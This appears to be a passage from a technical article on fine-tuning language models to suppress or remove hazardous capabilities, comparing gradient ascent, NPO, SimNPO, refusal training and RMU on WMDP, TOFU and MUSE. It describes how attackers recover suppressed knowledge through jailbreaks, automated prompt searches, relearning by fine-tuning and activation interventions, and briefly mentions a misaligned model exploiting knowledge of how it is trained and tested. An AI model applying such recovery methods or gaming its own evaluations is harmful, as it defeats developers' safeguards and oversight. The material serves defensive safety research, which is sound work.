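# Fine-tuning language models to suppress or remove capabilities, with full weight updates and with low-rank adapters (LoRA)

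## What it means to train a capability away

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and some of what it learns can do harm. Virology papers and guides to breaking into computer networks, for example, contain dual-use knowledge, which is useful to attackers as well as to doctors and defenders. A developer who finds such knowledge or skills in a trained model can try to remove them with further training, called unlearning. The term refers to the aim of the training, so an unlearned model may have lost the knowledge or may still contain it but no longer show it.

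The developer wants to remove a capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, as opposed to what the model usually does. A model that declines every ordinary question about picking locks still has the capability if a determined person can get the instructions from it.

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns a text into a prediction of the next word or word fragment. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those predictions are. For language models it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient is a list of how fast the loss would change, for each weight, as that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Each training step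 moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times.

Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a model that has already gone through its main training (pretraining), using far fewer examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. Developers mostly fine-tune to add something, such as a conversational manner. Removing a capability is harder, because a model's knowledge of a subject such as virology is spread across weights that also serve other purposes.

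Developers can also intervene before or after fine-tuning. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating capability control as a goal separate from alignment, describes three layers, in order: choosing the training data, unlearning, and putting filters and monitors around the deployed system.

### Refusing, failing and not knowing

Suppose a model's training documents included papers on a dangerous virus, and these papers name a laboratory method for making the virus spread more easily. A user asks the model for the method's name.

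One model was fine-tuned on examples of refusals, and it learned to recognise this kind of question and reply that it cannot help. The name of the method the question asks for is still in its weights, so a user who disguises the question well enough may get it.

Another model tries to answer but gets it wrong, naming an unrelated technique or producing gibberish, however the user phrases the question. The name appears to be missing, but the weights may still hold it, disconnected from the part of the computation that produces answers. In that case, a little further training can restore the connection.

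If a model's weights do not contain the name, there is no knowledge to restore. The model can guess, and it could learn the name from the papers, but this would take about as much text and computation as it would for a model that had never been trained on them.

Refusing and failing are both forms of suppression, meaning that the model no longer shows a capability though its weights may still hold it. If the model doesn't know, the capability has been removed, meaning that the weights no longer hold it and regaining it takes about as much training as learning it anew. Suppression and removal are hard to tell apart because a model that fails and one that doesn't know can give identical answers. Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish them. They give an attacker some of the facts that the model should have lost and see whether the attacker can use them to recover other facts that can't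 be guessed from the first set. If the attacker recovers the other facts, they must have been in the weights all along.

The boundary between suppression and removal is not entirely sharp. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate level between "behavioral suppression" and "true forgetting", at which the knowledge has grown weaker in the model's activations (the numbers it computes inside its layers while reading) but someone can still recover part of it. Because removal depends on how hard the knowledge is to recover, such a model counts as suppressed, though more deeply than one that only refuses to answer.

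### The objective

Rathi (2026) describes the developer's aim as reducing undesired capabilities without harming desired ones: the model should still help with biology research and should not help to synthesise a bioweapon. Most unlearning methods translate this double aim into a sum of two losses. In the form that *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives, with the notation shortened, training looks for the weights θ that

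minimise L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The developer computes L_forget on a forget set, the text or examples that represent what the model should lose, and defines it so that it falls as the model gets worse at that material. L_retain comes from a retain set, which represents what the model should keep, and it rises as the model gets worse there. The positive number λ sets how much L_retain counts relative to L_forget. If λ is close to zero, training can easily lower the sum by damaging the whole model, since a model that produces only noise also does badly on the forget set. The weights hardly move when λ is very large, so the model forgets little.

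Papers differ in the signs they use and in where they put λ. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the ordinary prediction error for the forget term and therefore puts a minus sign in front of it. Shankar and colleagues attach λ to the forget term instead, so a larger λ means more forgetting.

The forget term also determines what the model does instead of answering. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes targeted methods, which train the model to give a chosen reply such as "I don't know", from untargeted methods, which train it away from the right answer without specifying what it should say instead. In the virus example, targeted training leads towards the model that refuses, while untargeted training leads towards the one that fails.

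The choice of forget and retain sets matters as much as the formula. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove hazardous biology and hacking knowledge from several open models. Their forget sets were a collection of research papers for biology and a filtered crawl of GitHub, the code-sharing site, for cybersecurity. For the retain set, they first gathered harmless texts from the same two subjects, but found that their method worked better with general text from Wikipedia, because training on closely related material tended to restore the forgotten knowledge. However, the Wikipedia text contained little harmless virology, so the unlearned models lost introductory virology along with the hazardous kind.

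Neither loss term measures what the weights still contain. If the forget loss depends only on the model's outputs on the forget set, a model that still stores an answer but no longer retrieves it can score as well as a model that has lost the answer. A low forget loss at the end of training can therefore result from either suppression or removal, and developers need a separate test to distinguish them.

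### The ideal, and where it comes from

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces research on unlearning to data protection rules such as the "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. A model trained on that data may have memorised it, so deleting it from the company's database may not erase it completely.

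The obvious standard for a request of this kind is that the company should end up with the model it would have had without the record. If D is the whole training collection, D_f the forget set and D_r the rest, the ideal is a model trained from scratch on D_r alone. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so the strict definition compares probabilities. Unlearning is exact if it yields every possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Shankar and colleagues also set out a looser version that allows a small gap. For any group of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ. The closer ε and δ are to zero, the harder it is to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

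Developers can rarely afford to build the ideal. Pretraining a large model is the most expensive part of making it, and Liu and colleagues add that retraining requires access to the entire training collection, which few people outside the original developer have. One known shortcut splits the collection into parts from the beginning and keeps intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion affects only one part; at the scale of language models, Shankar and colleagues judge, its overhead is prohibitive. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a retrospective blog post, accordingly locates the appeal of unlearning in saving computation while ending up with something indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. The cost also weakens the evidence, since researchers who cannot retrain a large model have no ideal to hold their result against. (Filtering hazardous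 documents out before pretraining avoids the problem, for a developer who thinks of it in time.)

Unlearning research moved from personal records to copyrighted text, with a well-known attempt in 2023 to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, and then to hazardous knowledge. The last step changed the problem more than the terminology did. Someone who requests erasure can identify the records to remove, but no list exists of the documents that together make a model useful to someone building a bioweapon. For this reason, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning. They argue that capabilities arise from many pieces of knowledge combined, often across subjects, and that no single training example accounts for them.

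The retrained model is therefore a weaker standard for safety than for privacy. If a model that never saw the virus papers can work out the method from ordinary molecular biology, the danger remains even when the papers' influence has been completely removed. The retrained model is still a useful baseline for measuring how much training it takes to learn the material for the first time.

### Who might bring the capability back

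How much a developer has to achieve depends on who will try to undo it.

When users can only type prompts and read the replies, any kind of suppression is enough to handle casual questions. But determined users write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and some run automated searches over odd strings of characters until one works. The method has to hold for every input that such a search can reach, and refusal training has a poor record at this. Li and colleagues argue for unlearning because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model does not have. They would pair it with tiered access, so that vetted virologists and security professionals can still use the original model.

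A customer of a fine-tuning service sends in examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them without handing over the weights. The safeguard then has to survive some further training, which can cause relearning even when the customer means no harm. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which a small amount of benign, unrelated text brought back unlearned knowledge. The provider can run the unlearning again after the customer's training, just before the model goes into service, and Li and colleagues rely on this when they leave fine-tuning outside their threat model. The method must then take little enough compute to repeat for each customer, and it must leave the customer's own training intact.

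Anyone who has the weights of an open model can do all of this for as long as they like, and can also inspect and alter the model's internals. The developer cannot monitor them or recall the file. *Deep Ignorance*, a report from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes open models, argues that suppressing a capability after the model has learned it is plausible only where users reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors. For open weights, the method has to remove the capability, or at least provide enough tamper resistance (the amount of further training that a safeguard withstands) to discourage attempts to restore it. Shankar and colleagues require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge in general, and report that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it.

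The remaining threat is that a model can rebuild a lost capability from what it has kept, even without an attacker. For example, it might work out how to exploit a security hole from basic programming concepts. Barez and colleagues regard this as a limit on unlearning even when the unlearning has worked. They also discuss knowledge that a misaligned model might use for its own ends, such as how its developers train and test it. Training the model to refuse requests is little help there, because nobody has made a request. To guard against reconstruction of a capability, the developer has to expand the forget set to include the knowledge it could be rebuilt from, much of which legitimate users need.

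### How researchers measure the result

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues built it from 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid spreading dangerous information, they wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge rather than the most dangerous facts. To test this approach, they withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, was about as accurate on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

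Each WMDP question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25%. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% in biology and 44.0% in cybersecurity, about 39 and 19 points above chance. According to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), unlearning is usually considered successful when the model scores around 25% on WMDP and its general knowledge stays close to the original model's.

Researchers measure general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. It can reveal when a method removes a capability by damaging the model broadly. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, an older method called LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score on WMDP only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 44.7% and its conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00. An average over all of MMLU can still hide local damage. With Li and colleagues'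 own method, the overall score fell by only one point, although accuracy on virology and computer security fell steeply. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore scores subjects close to the target separately from the rest, but most papers still report the overall average.

TOFU and MUSE test a model's memory of particular texts. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors. Researchers first teach a model the authors' biographies and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the biographies are artificial and few, researchers can also train a comparison model that never saw the deleted ones, an ideal that is available in few other settings. TOFU is easier than the case that worries safety researchers, in which hazardous knowledge enters a model from many scattered documents during pretraining. MUSE uses real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC News. According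 to *UnlearningSoup* (2026), one MUSE measure supplies the beginning of a passage and scores how closely the model continues it word for word, while another scores answers to questions about the content. The two measures can disagree because a model may forget the wording but still know the content.

WMDP is the main benchmark in work on dangerous capabilities, and its limits follow from how researchers score it. The test software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the answer, without having the model write a reply. A model that only refuses can therefore keep its full score, which makes WMDP a reasonable way to distinguish refusing from failing, but a low score doesn't establish that the model lacks the knowledge. Shankar and colleagues report an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an unlearned model's biology score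 returned to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning, after an intervention on its activations that left its weights unchanged, so the model had kept the knowledge despite its lower score. A score well below the 25% expected from guessing is also a reason to suspect that knowledge remains, because a model can consistently avoid the right letter only if something in its weights distinguishes that letter from the others.

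High scores can also mislead. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high WMDP score may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the many steps of building a weapon. Choosing from listed answers is also easier than producing one without options, and a model may choose correctly from a vague association. The blog post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* therefore measures free-text answers and refusal rates as well as multiple-choice scores. Even a full set of such questions covers only the facts its writers thought to ask about, and a model that has lost all of those facts may still be able to accomplish the same task in another way.

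## Training against the model's outputs

The most direct way to suppress a text is to train the model to give it a low probability. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) call such methods output-level, as opposed to methods that act on activations or selected parameters. The forget loss in these methods depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which are words and word fragments. The probability p of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it, so log p is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. If the forget set consists of plain documents instead of questions and answers, each passage takes the place of the reply.

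### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log p. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set by stepping in the opposite direction, which amounts to using log p as the forget loss. Jang and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2022, and several groups built on it in 2023. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the model learned a text by gradient descent, gradient ascent on that text should roughly undo the training.

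The difficulty is that −log p has no upper bound. It is 4.6 when p is 0.01, and every hundredfold reduction in p adds another 4.6. A user would hardly notice if the probability of a reply fell from one in ten thousand to one in a million, but that drop improves the forget loss as much as the drop from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

The gradient has the same problem. For each token in its vocabulary, a model computes a raw score called a logit, z, and converts the logits into probabilities:

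p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The derivative of −log p for the target token with respect to its own logit is −(1 − p). Gradient ascent therefore pushes that logit down with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. In ordinary training the push fades as p rises towards 1, but under gradient ascent it grows towards its maximum of 1 as p falls towards 0. The push is therefore strongest when little of the target behaviour is left to remove, and it continues until the developer stops training.

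Meanwhile, the training steps keep changing weights that the model also uses for other texts. Each step raises the logits of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so it most strengthens the next most likely tokens, whether or not they make sense.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using Llama-2-7B-chat, and named the result catastrophic collapse. They measured forgetting by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares how the unlearned model and a model retrained without the deleted authors rank right answers against wrong ones. They counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they deleted 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell steeply, because further training made the model unlike one that had never read about those authors.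 With 5% deleted, general ability soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. The position of the peak varied from task to task with no clear pattern, so it would be hard for a developer to know when to stop.

### Gradient difference

Gradient difference adds a retain term. Training minimises

log p(forget text) + λ · [−log p(retain text)]

averaged over each set, so the model moves away from one set of texts while it keeps practising the other. In some versions the retain term instead measures how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from those of the original model.

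The extra retain term protects much of the model's general ability. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 5% of the TOFU authors. Gradient ascent alone reduced the model's utility score from 0.62 to 0.00, while gradient difference reduced it only to 0.56. Forget quality was below 0.00000001 in both cases, so neither method made the model resemble the retrained one.

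Adding a retain term also doesn't fix the flaw in the forget term, which can fall without limit. Because the retain loss cannot fall below zero, training can go on lowering the sum by pushing the forget set further down. In the experiment with 1% of the authors, Zhang and colleagues found that forget quality peaked at the sixth step with or without a retain term. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran gradient difference for longer than usual on newer Llama models. A combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility rose briefly and then fell towards zero.

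Sample answers from their experiments show that a model can retain information it was trained to forget while losing other knowledge. After unlearning with gradient difference, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters still listed, almost word for word, the themes of an author it was supposed to forget. But it had lost a fact from the retain set, that another author's parents were agricultural engineers, and it named Australia instead of New Zealand as the first country to give women the vote.

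### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the collapse. Its update for each reply has the same direction as in gradient ascent but shrinks as the reply becomes less probable.

They derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model to favour some replies over others. Each DPO example contains a question, a preferred reply and a rejected one. For any reply, let r be its new probability divided by its old one, where the old probability comes from a frozen copy of the model made before training, called the reference model. The DPO loss is

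−(1/β) · log σ(β log r_preferred − β log r_rejected)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. An unlearning example has a reply to reject but no preferred reply, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred term and doubled the result:

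L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

The two forms are equal because σ(−β log r) = 1/(1 + r^β). At the start of training r is 1, so with β = 0.1 the loss is about 13.9. As r approaches 0, the NPO loss falls toward its lower bound of 0, whereas the gradient ascent loss has no lower bound.

Its gradient explains how the floor affects training. Differentiating log(1 + r^β) gives β · r^β/(1 + r^β) times the gradient of log r. Since the old probability is a constant, the gradient of log r is also the gradient of log p, and therefore

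∇L_NPO = W · ∇log p, with W = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

The factor ∇log p is the gradient that gradient ascent uses, and W is a weight that depends on how far the reply's probability has already fallen. With β = 0.1, r and W are both 1 before the first step, so NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. When log r reaches −20, r^β is e^(−2), or 0.135, and W has dropped to about 0.24. At log r = −50, W is about 0.013, so the gradient for that reply is little more than a hundredth of what gradient ascent would apply. These values of log r are less extreme than they look, because they cover the whole reply. In a reply of forty tokens, log r = −20 means that each token's probability has fallen, on average, to about 61% of its old value.

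A larger β makes the weight fall sooner. With β = 1, the weight is 0.013 at log r = −5. As β approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 throughout, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

Replies that the model has already forgotten thus contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The gradient then comes mainly from replies that are still probable and from the retain term, which no longer has to offset an ever-growing forget term. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simplified case, logistic regression on forget examples that barely overlap, that gradient ascent moves the model a distance proportional to the number of steps, whereas under NPO the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps move the model about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but only a roughly fixed amount further under NPO. Because a logarithm still grows without bound, NPO delays the damage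 but does not rule it out.

In the 2024 experiments, NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that reached a forget quality above 0.05 on 10% of the TOFU authors while largely preserving utility. With a heavier retain term, it also passed that threshold when the researchers deleted 50% and 90% of the data. To their surprise, a moderate retain term improved forgetting as well as utility. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of a good answer while NPO changes the facts, so that the model answers like one that had never seen the authors. In later experiments by Choi and colleagues, the NPO model kept the fact about the agricultural engineers but, like the gradient-difference model, credited Eugene O'Neill's *Long Day's Journey into Night* to Brendan Behan.

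### SimNPO and weights for single tokens

NPO weights each reply by how far its probability has moved from the reference model's, and Fan and colleagues traced two weaknesses to this. First, r starts at 1 for every reply, so all the weights start near 1, however well the model had memorised each reply. Early training therefore works much like gradient ascent, and much of the loss in utility occurs then. Second, NPO was less effective on short replies. On 5% of TOFU, forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the replies and 0.81 for the longer half. Fan and colleagues argue that long replies are easier to forget and that NPO keeps giving them weight that should go to the short ones.

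Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model. It replaces log r with log p divided by n, the number of tokens in the reply. If q is the typical probability of a token in the reply (the geometric mean, p^(1/n)), the weight on the gradient becomes

(1/n) · 2q^β/(1 + q^β)

*GRACE* (2026), a study of how to select forget examples, uses β = 3.5. At this setting, the starting factor before division by n is 0.82 for a reply with q = 0.9 and 0.16 for a reply with q = 0.5. From the first step, training therefore concentrates on text the model has memorised strongly. In the TOFU test, SimNPO achieved a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, with nearly the same utility (0.58 and 0.57).

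On news articles from the MUSE benchmark, both losses suppressed the exact text more than retraining without the articles would have, but left much of the content. Fan and colleagues found that NPO lowered the score for continuing the articles word for word from 58.3 to 2.5, compared with 20.8 for a retrained model. The score for answering questions about the articles fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, compared with 33.3 for the retrained model. SimNPO lowered the word-for-word score to 2.3 and the question score to 44.8. The losses directly penalise particular strings of tokens, and a model can express the same fact in many other strings.

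*CALIBURN* (2026) also objects that NPO and SimNPO apply one weight to a whole reply. If a reply names a dangerous laboratory method, only a few of its tokens carry the name, and the others may be ordinary grammar that the model needs elsewhere. Weighted gradient ascent, one of the methods compared in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), weights each token separately. It multiplies the token's loss by a power of the token's current probability, so it does little to further suppress tokens that are already improbable.

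### Training towards a substitute answer

The losses so far are all untargeted. For targeted unlearning, a developer can pair each question x in the forget set with a substitute reply ỹ and minimise −log p(ỹ given x), usually with a retain term. The substitute may be a refusal, "I don't know" or a harmless, plausible-sounding reply. Eldan and Russinovich used plausible-sounding replies in their 2023 attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter, and produced them with the help of language models and carefully designed prompts.

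Training on substitute answers is ordinary training on new text, so the gradient shrinks as the substitutes become likely, and the forget term cannot diverge. However, this method needs questions to pair with the substitute answers, whereas gradient ascent and NPO can work on plain documents.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" lowers the probability of the old answer only indirectly. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1, so once the opening of "I don't know" is nearly certain, the opening of the old answer must be improbable. But no training example continues from the old answer's first words, so the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of its later tokens. Given the words before them, those tokens may remain as probable as they were. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of every token in the old answer.

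Fan and colleagues included training towards "I don't know" in their TOFU comparison. Utility was 0.57, the same as with NPO, but forget quality was again below 0.00000001. Forget quality depends on how the model ranks right answers against wrong ones, not on whether it gives the right answers when asked, so the low value suggests that the model kept much of its original ranking even though it was trained to refuse.

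The methods also produce different replies. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the answers of a Llama model to all 400 questions in a TOFU forget set after SimNPO. The model never refused, and a classifier trained to detect gibberish gave its answers an average probability of 0.87 of being clean text. Most were presumably fluent but wrong. For instance, when Choi and colleagues asked their NPO model about an invented author who writes on health, it described works that mixed magic, reality and folklore. A user who believes such an answer is misled, while a refusal at least signals that something is missing. However, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained towards "I don't know" also gave that reply to common-sense questions.

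The two approaches can be combined. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes a version that uses the full DPO loss, with the refusal as the preferred reply and the old answer as the rejected one. Training then makes the refusal more likely relative to the old answer. In Zhang and colleagues' small synthetic tests, DPO with a retain term avoided the collapse seen with gradient ascent, but it produced the same excess of refusals on TOFU.

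Choosing a substitute response is harder when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *CiPO* (2026) describes one variant that replaces only the final answer with "I don't know" and another that also replaces the reasoning. The first variant leaves the original reasoning in the training text, so it still trains the model to write out the information that fine-tuning is meant to remove.

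Researchers disagree about what a refusal means. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) treats refusal as the sign of true unlearning and a wrong answer as obfuscation. Its method trains the model to assign equal probability to each option in multiple-choice questions about a person. After this training, the model refused more than 90% of open-ended questions about that person. The refusal rate alone is weak evidence of removal. It is more informative that, on probing questions, the model was about as uncertain as one choosing at random. The experiments covered only facts about people, in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

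### The losses compared on one model

Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO are still standard baselines in papers such as *TULIP* (2026), and researchers also apply them with LoRA adapters, as in *GRACE*. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different models, data and settings. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) therefore introduced a shared framework and compared eight methods on ten measures.

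*Contrastive Representation Shaping* applied all three losses to Zephyr-7B, the small open model from the original WMDP experiments. It used the cybersecurity part of that benchmark, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.2% | 48.6% |
| NPO | 33.1% | 53.1% |
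| SimNPO | 28.9% | 52.6% |

Gradient difference brought the hazardous score almost to chance but lowered the general-knowledge score by 9.5 points. NPO lowered general knowledge by 5 points and left the hazardous score 8 points above chance. SimNPO lowered general knowledge about as much as NPO but left the hazardous score only 4 points above chance, so it had the best trade-off of the three.

Choi and colleagues also found the same contrast between gradient difference and NPO in biology on Zephyr-7B. Gradient difference lowered the biology score from 63.9% to 29.2% and MMLU from 58.8% to 45.3%. NPO preserved more general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 54.2%, but its biology score was still 51.2%. The weight in NPO that protects the model from collapse also slows forgetting, and here the model still showed most of its hazardous knowledge in an ordinary test.

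Each of these figures comes from one training setup and would change with a different λ or number of steps. The results also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately. When Choi and colleagues switched to one that treats each weight matrix as a whole, NPO's biology score fell to 40.9% and its MMLU score rose to 55.8%. Gradient difference also improved, with a biology score of 27.9% and an MMLU score of 50.8%. It recovered about 5.6 of the 13.5 MMLU points that unlearning had removed, without any change to the loss.

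## Training against the model's internal activations

Output-level losses penalise only particular wordings of a fact, so a developer may instead train against the earlier activations that the model uses to process any text on the subject. The loss pushes the activations on hazardous text into a state that the rest of the model cannot use, and it doesn't depend on any right or wrong answer.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token, and the next layer takes these vectors as input. During pretraining, the later layers adapted to vectors of a typical length and direction. If fine-tuning makes an early layer produce very different vectors whenever the text concerns virology, the later layers are unlikely to produce a sensible answer, however the user phrases the question.

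This approach suits hazardous knowledge because it needs only documents about the subject. Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of training since they wanted a method that could suppress knowledge of a whole field using a limited sample of text.

### Representation misdirection for unlearning

Their method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The developer first chooses a layer ℓ. Li and colleagues searched from the third layer to the last and chose early ones: layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 in Yi-34B. The developer then draws a random vector u, with each entry picked at random between 0 and 1, rescales it to length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training.

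Let h_θ(t) be the vector at layer ℓ for token t in the model under training, and h_0(t) the same vector in a frozen copy of the original. The two loss terms are

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h_θ(t) − h_0(t)‖²

where ‖v‖² is the squared length of a vector, the sum of the squares of its entries. Training minimises L_forget + α · L_retain. The first term pulls every activation on forget text towards the single point c·u, and the second holds activations on retain text where they were.

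This forget loss cannot fall below zero, unlike the negated loss that gradient ascent minimizes. Its gradient with respect to an activation h is proportional to h − c·u, so the gradient shrinks as h approaches the target c·u and is zero at the target.

The number c sets the length of the target vector, and so how far the activations have to move. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B and Mixtral. The retain weight α sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the activations on ordinary text. They set it to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral. These weights are large because the retain loss starts at zero, when the model and its frozen copy are identical. With the Zephyr-7B settings, moving the retain activations by a distance of 0.1 adds 12 to the total loss. For comparison, the squared length of the target vector c·u is about 42.

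Training changes only the MLPs in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. MLPs are the blocks that process each token's vector separately, and according to Li and colleagues, they are where the model encodes knowledge. The loss is computed at layer ℓ, so training can skip the layers above it, which saves memory. To suppress two subjects, the developer alternates between updates on biology text and updates on cybersecurity text.

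The first version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations towards a direction that was supposed to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. The later version simplified this by using a random direction, after experiments indicated that the suppression came from making the activations longer and that a random direction worked just as well. In Yi-34B, the activations on forget text grew sharply after about 200 training steps. On harmless biology and computing texts that were not used in training, the activations stayed close to those of the original model.

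### Results in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models that were then among the strongest of their size. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the model's replies.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
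| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Every score on the targeted hazardous topics fell to within 9 points of chance, while general knowledge scores fell by at most 2 points. The chemistry questions also test selectivity, because Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the training. They were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the drawbacks. Zephyr-7B's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, and the other two models' scores fell by about 3 points and half a point.

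RMU beat only weak methods in this experiment. Besides LLMU, they included SCRUB and SSD, two methods designed for image classifiers. Neither brought Zephyr-7B's biology score below 43.8%, and both lowered its MMLU score by at least 6.9 points. SimNPO is a fairer comparison. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping*, it lowered the same model's cybersecurity score about as much as RMU did but left its MMLU score 4.5 points lower.

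Part of that advantage may come from tuning. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, searched for good retain weights for several output-level methods on Zephyr-7B. With those weights, NPO and SimNPO lowered MMLU by 1 to 1.5 points less than the activation-based method the paper studied. RMU lowered MMLU by 3.1 points in their experiments, compared with 1 point in the original, but it also reduced the average of the two hazardous scores further, to 26.5%. RMU is still a common baseline for newer methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that one of these, UUE, has lower WMDP scores and a slightly higher MMLU score than RMU on Zephyr-7B and the much smaller Phi-1.5B.

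### What the disturbed model writes

An RMU model typically writes gibberish when a user asks about the target subject. Li and colleagues saw this when they attacked Yi-34B with an automated search for character strings that make a model answer. They used one biology question and one cybersecurity question, reworded so that the original model refused them. The search got past the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. After 2,500 steps against the unlearned model, which took more than seven hours on a data-centre GPU, the model still only repeated single letters and a few stray words. The test covered only these two questions, and the attack could alter only the prompt, not the weights or activations.

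Gibberish is less likely to mislead a user than the fluent errors NPO tends to produce, but it is less useful than a refusal because the user can't tell whether the model lacks the information, is withholding it or has broken down. Because RMU also suppresses introductory virology, a student with an ordinary question may get the same gibberish as an attacker. Anyone who asks about a range of subjects can also tell from the output which ones the developer targeted.

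WMDP scores don't measure this behaviour, since a model that writes nonsense and one that writes fluent wrong answers can both score 25%.

### Representation noising and variants of RMU

Rosati and colleagues proposed representation noising in 2024 as a defence against harmful fine-tuning. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. RMU pulls all of these activations towards one point, whereas representation noising reduces the difference between a batch of activations and a set of noise samples, and does so at many layers rather than one. It aims to remove as much useful structure from the activations as possible, because an attacker's fine-tuning would build on whatever remains.

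Several later methods keep RMU's two loss terms and change the target. Shen and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid gibberish. Their method, as Dang and colleagues describe it, uses reference prompts such as questions about things that do not exist. The original model stays coherent when it processes questions it cannot answer, so training moves the activations on forget text into the same region as the activations on those prompts. ReVa (Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random direction with one associated with refusal, so that the model is more honest about not answering.

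Other variants change the strength of the push or the way training protects ordinary text. A fixed strength c is hard to carry over from one layer to another because activations tend to have larger norms in later layers. Adaptive RMU (2025) therefore makes c proportional to the norm of the original activation. A 2026 method adds random noise during training to make the unlearned model more robust. Some researchers alter only selected components of the activations. Circuit breakers use low-rank adapters to redirect activations on harmful requests.

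### Choosing the direction

If the direction has no effect on how well RMU suppresses a subject, a developer can choose it for another purpose. Dang and colleagues tested directions that represent concepts the model already uses, such as truthfulness or refusal.

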